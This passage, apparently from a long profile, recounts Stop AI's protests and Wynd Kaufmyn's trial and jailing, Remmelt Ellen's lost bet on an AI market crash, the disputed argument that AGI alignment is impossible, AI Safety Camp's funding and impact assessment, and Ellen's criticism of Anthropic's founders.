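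Ellen, by then an adviser to Stop AI, wrote of feeling responsible for not noticing that Kirchner might "act out to this extent". There had been friction within the group, and Ellen and the organisers in California had pushed back on some matters, but Ellen had not expected this. In October 2024, Ellen had stated the group's rule against working with anyone who had violent plans. Nobody could have used the rule to identify Kirchner in advance, because he had often publicly committed to nonviolence and his friends believed him. One reader praised the group for removing him, warning the police and openly disavowing violence.

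In April 2026, a man allegedly tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Stop AI said the suspect had never been a member. He had joined its public forum months earlier, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped using the forum after learning that it would. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows these groups critically, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young and anxious followers. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. He warned that ignoring their concerns could also feed resentment.

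### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

The case that went to trial arose from a protest on 22 February 2025. Reichstadter locked a steel chain through the handles of OpenAI's front doors, and several protesters sat down in front. The police offered to let them continue protesting on the public pavement a few feet away, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. The protesters refused, so officers cited them and cut the chain.

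Reichstadter, Kirchner and Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for about 40 years, all faced charges. They admitted blocking the doors and wanted a trial so that a jury would hear about the danger of extinction. In November 2025 a member of their defence team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. The court postponed the trial to 5 December (Levy, 2025, *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*) and then to late January. On 4 December, police arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI for allegedly breaking an order to stay away. By then he no longer belonged to Stop AI. UnHerd reported that he had left in August amid internal disputes, while the group later said it had removed him.

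Kaufmyn was the first member to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. A judge had thrown out the subpoena in December, but Kaufmyn hoped to issue a new one if the court allowed the defence. She expected the trial to last about ten days if the defence was allowed, and less time otherwise. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came to the press conference that morning in response to the group's emailed press release.

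In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. The Israeli news site ynet, in *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), reported that the jury was not persuaded that her fears justified breaking the law. This suggests that jurors considered and rejected the necessity defence, but does not establish that the judge formally allowed it. If the judge kept the defence from them, the verdict is not evidence of how serious they thought the danger was.

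The necessity defence was difficult to combine with Ellen's own argument, because necessity is meant for emergencies and he was describing a process that might take centuries. Ellen seems to have seen this problem, and based the plea on harms that OpenAI was allegedly already causing, such as copying people's work, using large amounts of energy and helping to spread disinformation. Kaufmyn, by contrast, told reporters in November 2025 that she and her co-defendants saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. Even on that timetable, the blockade was a weak way to prevent the harm, because it took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed.

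An acquittal would not have given Stop AI the freedom it wanted either, because prosecutors could still have charged Kaufmyn or anyone else for the next blockade.

Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail, and ynet expected her to serve about half of that under California's rules. She entered jail on 14 August 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026), which described her as probably the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. The sentence drew attention that the trial's opening had not. From jail she spoke to the American news programme Democracy Now! about extinction, but also about surveillance, lost jobs and the use of AI in Gaza (*AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*). Her combination of present harms and extinction was close to the appeal that Ellen had recommended since 2023.

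### Forecasts and a lost bet

Most of Ellen's claims about AGI concern a future too distant to check, but a few have dates. In October 2024 Ellen wrote that "AGI in a year" made no sense, because AI would first have to learn to deal with a large and messy world. The year passed without AGI as Ellen defines it, though the forecast was fairly safe because that definition requires AGI to be self-sufficient.

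On 8 April 2025, in *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds*, Ellen offered to bet that there would be an AI market crash within a year. Ellen would receive $25,000 if there was a crash and pay $3,125 if there was not, and so would gain on average if the chance of a crash was above one in nine. Ellen thought a crash likely within five years, and planned to give the winnings to organisers who could act quickly to restrict the weakened companies.

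Marcus Abramovitch, another EA Forum user, agreed to a different version a month later. Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, set out the terms. Ellen would pay $5,000 if there was no crash by the end of 2026, and Abramovitch would pay $25,000 if there was. These odds were worse for Ellen, who now needed the chance of a crash to be above one in six, though the bet also ran for longer. A crash meant that at least two of three things happened:

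- OpenAI's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $400 million.
- The chipmaker Nvidia's data-centre revenue was below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

Ellen believed that AI companies were spending far more on data centres than their products could support. He expected a recession in the United States to reduce investment, and customers to cancel their subscriptions because cheaper or free models were good enough. One reader pointed out that the criteria for Ellen's bet required AI companies' revenues to fall by at least half, a much bigger change than a drop in investment. Ellen accepted this stricter condition in return for such favourable odds.

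Revenues rose instead. In early 2026 a commenter under *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* estimated that OpenAI had earned at least $3.3 billion in January and February, and Anthropic about $1.5 billion so far that year. Both had also passed their thresholds for 2025. The bet formally runs until the end of December 2026, but only the Nvidia condition remains, which is not enough for Ellen to win. Abramovitch agreed with the calculation, asked Ellen for the $5,000 and offered to make a similar bet again.

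Ellen needed only a one-in-six chance of winning for the bet to be worth making, so losing it does not show that it was foolish. The loss does count against Ellen's expectation that customers would settle for cheaper models, at least over this period. Ellen also predicted that a crash would probably come by 2029, which could still prove right.

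## How effective altruists, alignment researchers and funders responded

Ellen says that dozens of people in AI safety discussed the argument one-on-one with Ellen or Landry, and that most immediately doubted it and found reasons not to read further. Some explained why in public. Their judgement of the argument also came to affect whether people would fund AI Safety Camp.

### Whether the argument deserved study

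Paul Christiano replied to Ellen's December 2022 post about meeting Landry after what he called a light reading, and did not intend to read further. Ellen's links had led him to an essay in which Landry claimed it was "100% possible to know" that aligning AGI is "100% impossible". Landry compared his method to Galois theory, which mathematicians use to show that certain equations cannot be solved in certain ways, and to Gödel's theorem on the limits of formal proof. Christiano understood both and said he would welcome a similar result about alignment. But he thought Landry kept alluding to limits without stating them, and he saw nothing in the essay that distinguished building an AI from having a child, who will also change the world unpredictably.

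Christiano concluded that scientists would probably see the writing as crankery. He acknowledged that this might be a blind spot on their part, and suggested a clearer explanation as the next step.

Ellen's answer about the child was that children need the same conditions as other people, while AGI's hardware does not. Ellen also complained of a double standard, because Christiano had written that avoiding the worst misalignment "feels" possible and readers had accepted this without asking for a proof. But Christiano offered a hunch as a reason to do research, while Landry claimed certainty, which requires much more support.

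In a reply that Ellen posted, Landry said he had chosen the "100%" wording deliberately, to expose readers who cared more about social signalling than rigour. This did not help, because such wording also drives away sceptics who might have found a mistake. Ellen and Landry both pointed out that Gödel's work had also been hard to follow, but Gödel published a full proof that other logicians could check. Christiano asked for a link to Landry's proof, if there was one.

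In January 2024 Thomas Kwa estimated that Landry's writing was over 90% likely to be crankery. He repeated the charge that October, citing the claim of a proof, the references to famous theorems and the poem-like layout. Ellen replied that nobody had claimed a mathematical proof. He said Landry had done formal reasoning in his own notation, used line breaks to separate the parts of each claim, and mentioned the theorems only to show mathematicians what kind of reasoning to expect. He added that he and Landry had since stopped using the word "proof" because it misled people, and asked why Anders Sandberg would be working with a crank.

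Sandberg's involvement is good evidence that a serious researcher thinks the question can be made precise, but it does not show that he accepts Landry's conclusion. Kwa did not expect a joint paper to be crankery, but he defended Christiano for relying on warning signs rather than reading Landry's 517-page book on metaphysics in case Landry was a thinker of Gödel's calibre.

Ellen's best reply was that even if the argument is 95% likely to be unsound, the remaining 5% matters a great deal, because if the argument is sound, alignment researchers are working on an impossible problem. This is a good reason for somebody to check the argument, though not for every researcher to. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose money comes mostly from Jaan Tallinn, paid for a check through two grants totalling $305,000 to the project on Landry's argument.

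Lucius Bushnaq, who now works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, debated the argument with Ellen and Landry in a shared document while taking part in the camp's sixth edition. He found it unconvincing, could not get Ellen to see why, and stopped because the exchange had become draining. Ellen said he had kept investigating Bushnaq's objections afterwards. In the October 2024 discussion, Kwa raised two brief objections to the steps of the argument. Ellen answered at length and later noted that he had received no response. Mitchell and Leake had also debated the argument with Ellen, so the complaint that AI safety people would not listen is only partly right. In 2024 Ellen admitted that sharing some of the less polished texts had been a mistake.

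### The camp's money

In 2021 AI Safety Camp received $85,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within the EA movement, and $35,000 from another funder. By the winter of 2023–24 it was running its ninth edition without funding, with 130 participants on 26 projects. On 24 January 2024, Ellen and Linda Linsefors announced in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that there would be no tenth edition unless they received funding. Bushnaq had given €5,000. Other donors had offered $7,000 on Manifund, but would get it back if the total did not reach $28,000.

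Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had assessed the camp for the LTFF. In the discussion after the announcement, he said he had looked at the projects and research leads planned for 2023, found only a few that excited him, and recommended against a grant. He still thought the LTFF's earlier grants to the camp had been good. Ellen recalled that Habryka had also been unenthusiastic about the part of the programme on not building uncontrollable AI.

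Private donors saved the tenth edition, giving $65,500 through Manifund and $7,500 by other routes. Individual grantmakers at SFF added $30,000, though SFF made no main grant. In a final report, Ellen put the cost at $189,000, including $110,000 to pay three organisers and $76,000 for stipends for research leads and participants from low-income countries. At least $86,000 must therefore have come from other sources or savings.

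In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, the fundraiser for the next edition, Ellen asked for up to $300,000, which would have paid for 40 projects with stipends. By April 2026 the fundraiser had raised $45,115, mostly in two payments of $20,000 and $12,020. That was just above the $40,000 Ellen had said two organisers would need to run 25 projects.

### Ellen as a reason not to give

In a 2025 discussion of its funding, Habryka said he was not supporting the camp mainly because Ellen seemed to have "gone off the deep end", and that he would otherwise have considered filling the funding gap himself. He thought "stop AI" was a reasonable position.

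Ellen asked whether the problem was the Twitter posts, the intensity of the message or the argument about AGI. Habryka answered that Ellen kept making incomprehensible arguments, stated false things with great confidence, and reacted badly when people explained what was wrong. He said that many people close to the camp thought it had got worse. He also said he knew of at least three or four conversations in which people had hesitated over the camp because of Ellen, and that he too would advise against taking part.

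Linsefors replied that each organiser could accept projects independently, and that Ellen had not accepted any she would have rejected. Research leads ran accepted projects with very little involvement from the organisers. She asked Habryka in what way the camp had become worse.

Like Habryka, Bushnaq rejected Ellen's argument. He thought Ellen was wrong in a way that resembled what people mean by "crank". But he disagreed with Habryka about the camp, and gave $5,500 to its eleventh edition. Ellen had already been posting such arguments during the sixth edition, which Bushnaq thought was excellent and without which he might never have worked in AI safety.

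Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, gave $1,000 but hesitated to give more. He disliked the polarisation that campaigns to stop or pause AI create, and said that if he had to choose a side, he might well prefer AGI to come sooner. Chen doubted the goal itself, whereas clearer reasoning from Ellen might have won over Habryka. Ellen answered that alignment researchers also had reason to support slowing AI down, because it would give them more time. On Manifund, Linsefors said she supported all the stop/pause projects and had suggested listing them first on the camp's website. Unlike Ellen, she also thought technical alignment was worth attempting. She was leaving as an organiser because she was tired of the work, not because anything was wrong with the camp.

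### What the camp's record can show

Ellen told Chen that the camp had hosted about five stop/pause projects in each of 2024 and 2025, and about five times as many other projects. In their Manifund appeal for the tenth edition, the organisers had hoped to increase the number of projects restricting corporate AI from four to fifteen, but this did not happen. Even if every stop/pause project was worthless, that would directly affect only about a sixth of the camp's work. These figures and Linsefors's account of how projects were chosen make it unlikely that Ellen's beliefs directly lowered the quality of most projects.

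Applications for the tenth edition of AI Safety Camp rose by 65% to 405, which is evidence that people were not generally avoiding it. But interest in AI safety was growing, so the total could have risen even if some of the strongest candidates had gone elsewhere because of Ellen.

The most detailed evidence comes from Arb Research, a consultancy that the organisers paid $10,000 to assess the camp. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, tried to count the people who became AI safety researchers because of the camp. They surveyed participants from every edition and got 24 replies, about a tenth of the total. Four said the camp had been pivotal in starting their alignment research. Because people with strong opinions are more likely to answer surveys, Arb also traced the careers of 101 participants in the fourth, fifth and sixth editions. Of these,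 21 had not published on AI or AI safety before the camp but had done so afterwards, not counting their camp projects. Arb then excluded those with earlier research experience in related fields, which left eight whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

From this, Arb estimated that 5–10% of participants became researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. Assuming 100 participants and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, it put the cost at roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, or $60,000 on the most pessimistic assumptions. For comparison, LTFF grants for people to build their skills averaged $53,000 a year. The camp's tenth edition actually cost $189,000, which with 100 participants would be about $19,000 to $38,000 per new researcher.

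That calculation holds only if the later editions were as good at producing researchers as the earlier ones, which Habryka disputed. The three editions that Arb tracked took place before Ellen had fully accepted Landry's argument. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, objected that the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants to be assessed as one programme. Arb did not assess the quality of anyone's research. Two of its directors were camp alumni, though Holton, who led the investigation, was not.

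Arb's results therefore support the camp's early reputation but provide little evidence about its quality after the shift. Even a clear decline would be hard to blame on Ellen, because other things had changed too. The camp had begun to rely on little-known research leads who applied with their own ideas, which Linsefors defended as a way to involve people whom more selective programmes miss. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 had also left less money for AI safety projects in general.

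### Popular and unpopular posts

*Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* had a score of −13 on the EA Forum, while a comment warning that the press release would hurt the cause had 121. Some of Ellen's posts on LessWrong, published under the name Remmelt, were better received. A September 2025 post criticising Anthropic's leading researchers had 129 points by June 2026, and another, on opposition to AI among speakers at a national conservative conference, had 152.

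These posts appeared on different forums, so a comparison within LessWrong is fairer. Between July and October 2025, Ellen published four posts there about evolution and the control of AGI, which scored between 2 and 17. LessWrong readers were evidently much more interested in Ellen's views on companies and politics than in the argument behind them. The conservative conference post linked to an article in The Verge, so its score probably reflects interest in the news more than trust in Ellen. The Anthropic post is better evidence because it was a long argument by Ellen.

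### The case against Anthropic

Ellen argued in that post that the researchers who founded Anthropic had acted as "moderate accelerationists", meaning they sped up AI while claiming to make it safer. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei and his colleagues had rapidly scaled up the GPT models. They then founded a company that was supposed to put safety first but competed on capabilities. Ellen thought these two actions had brought dangerous AI so much closer that no later safety work could make up for it. Ellen also accused the founders of promoting minimal, voluntary safeguards, weakening regulation and building ties with the military. The post left out many good things that Anthropic staff had done, and Ellen acknowledged that this felt unfair.

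Tallinn, who had invested in Anthropic, replied that he appreciated the post but doubted that his money had made much difference. Prominent AI founders can easily raise funds, and he expected that Anthropic would have turned to venture capital from the start without him. He also used the proceeds of his AI investments to pay for safety work. He acknowledged that having investors known for caring about safety might have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, in which case the investors' reputation may have sped up AI more than their money did.

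An Anthropic employee who had joined in 2021 called the post one-sided and said many of its factual claims were wrong. The employee considered Karen Hao, a journalist whose reporting Ellen relied on heavily, an unreliable source on Anthropic, but did not have time to respond in detail. Another commenter supported part of Ellen's case, recalling that Dustin Moskovitz had sincerely believed Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI. Some Anthropic employees had told the commenter that the company had never explicitly committed to one.

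Other critics disagreed with Ellen about strategy. One argued that if everyone who worries about AI avoids working on its capabilities, people who worry less will do the work, and the delay will be too small to justify leaving it to them. Another pointed out that it is much easier to double the small sum spent on AI safety than to noticeably reduce the hundreds of billions spent on AI. Both critics assume that careful developers or more safety research can improve the outcome, which Ellen denies.

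### The camp in 2026

The eleventh edition went ahead in early 2026. One participant was a US government official with a national security background who was working on how to design mass movements for safe AI and planned to move into AI safety full-time.

SFF offered to match up to $90,000 in donations to the next edition until 31 March, according to Manifund's *12th edition of AI Safety Camp*. The organisers needed up to $126,000 for basic costs. By late November, Ellen's Manifund account showed one donation of $40,000 for the edition and four small ones totalling $290. Even if SFF matched all of this, the total would be about $80,000, well short of the full $126,000.

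The organisers also planned to examine the assumptions behind proposed research more rigorously, which may reassure people who thought the camp accepted too many weak projects. They intended to start their own projects on neglected problems, particularly slowing down AI. This would give more weight to the work Chen had been reluctant to fund. In late 2026 Ellen was still coordinating the stop/pause projects, and Robert Kralisch, an independent alignment researcher, was responsible for the technical and conceptual ones.
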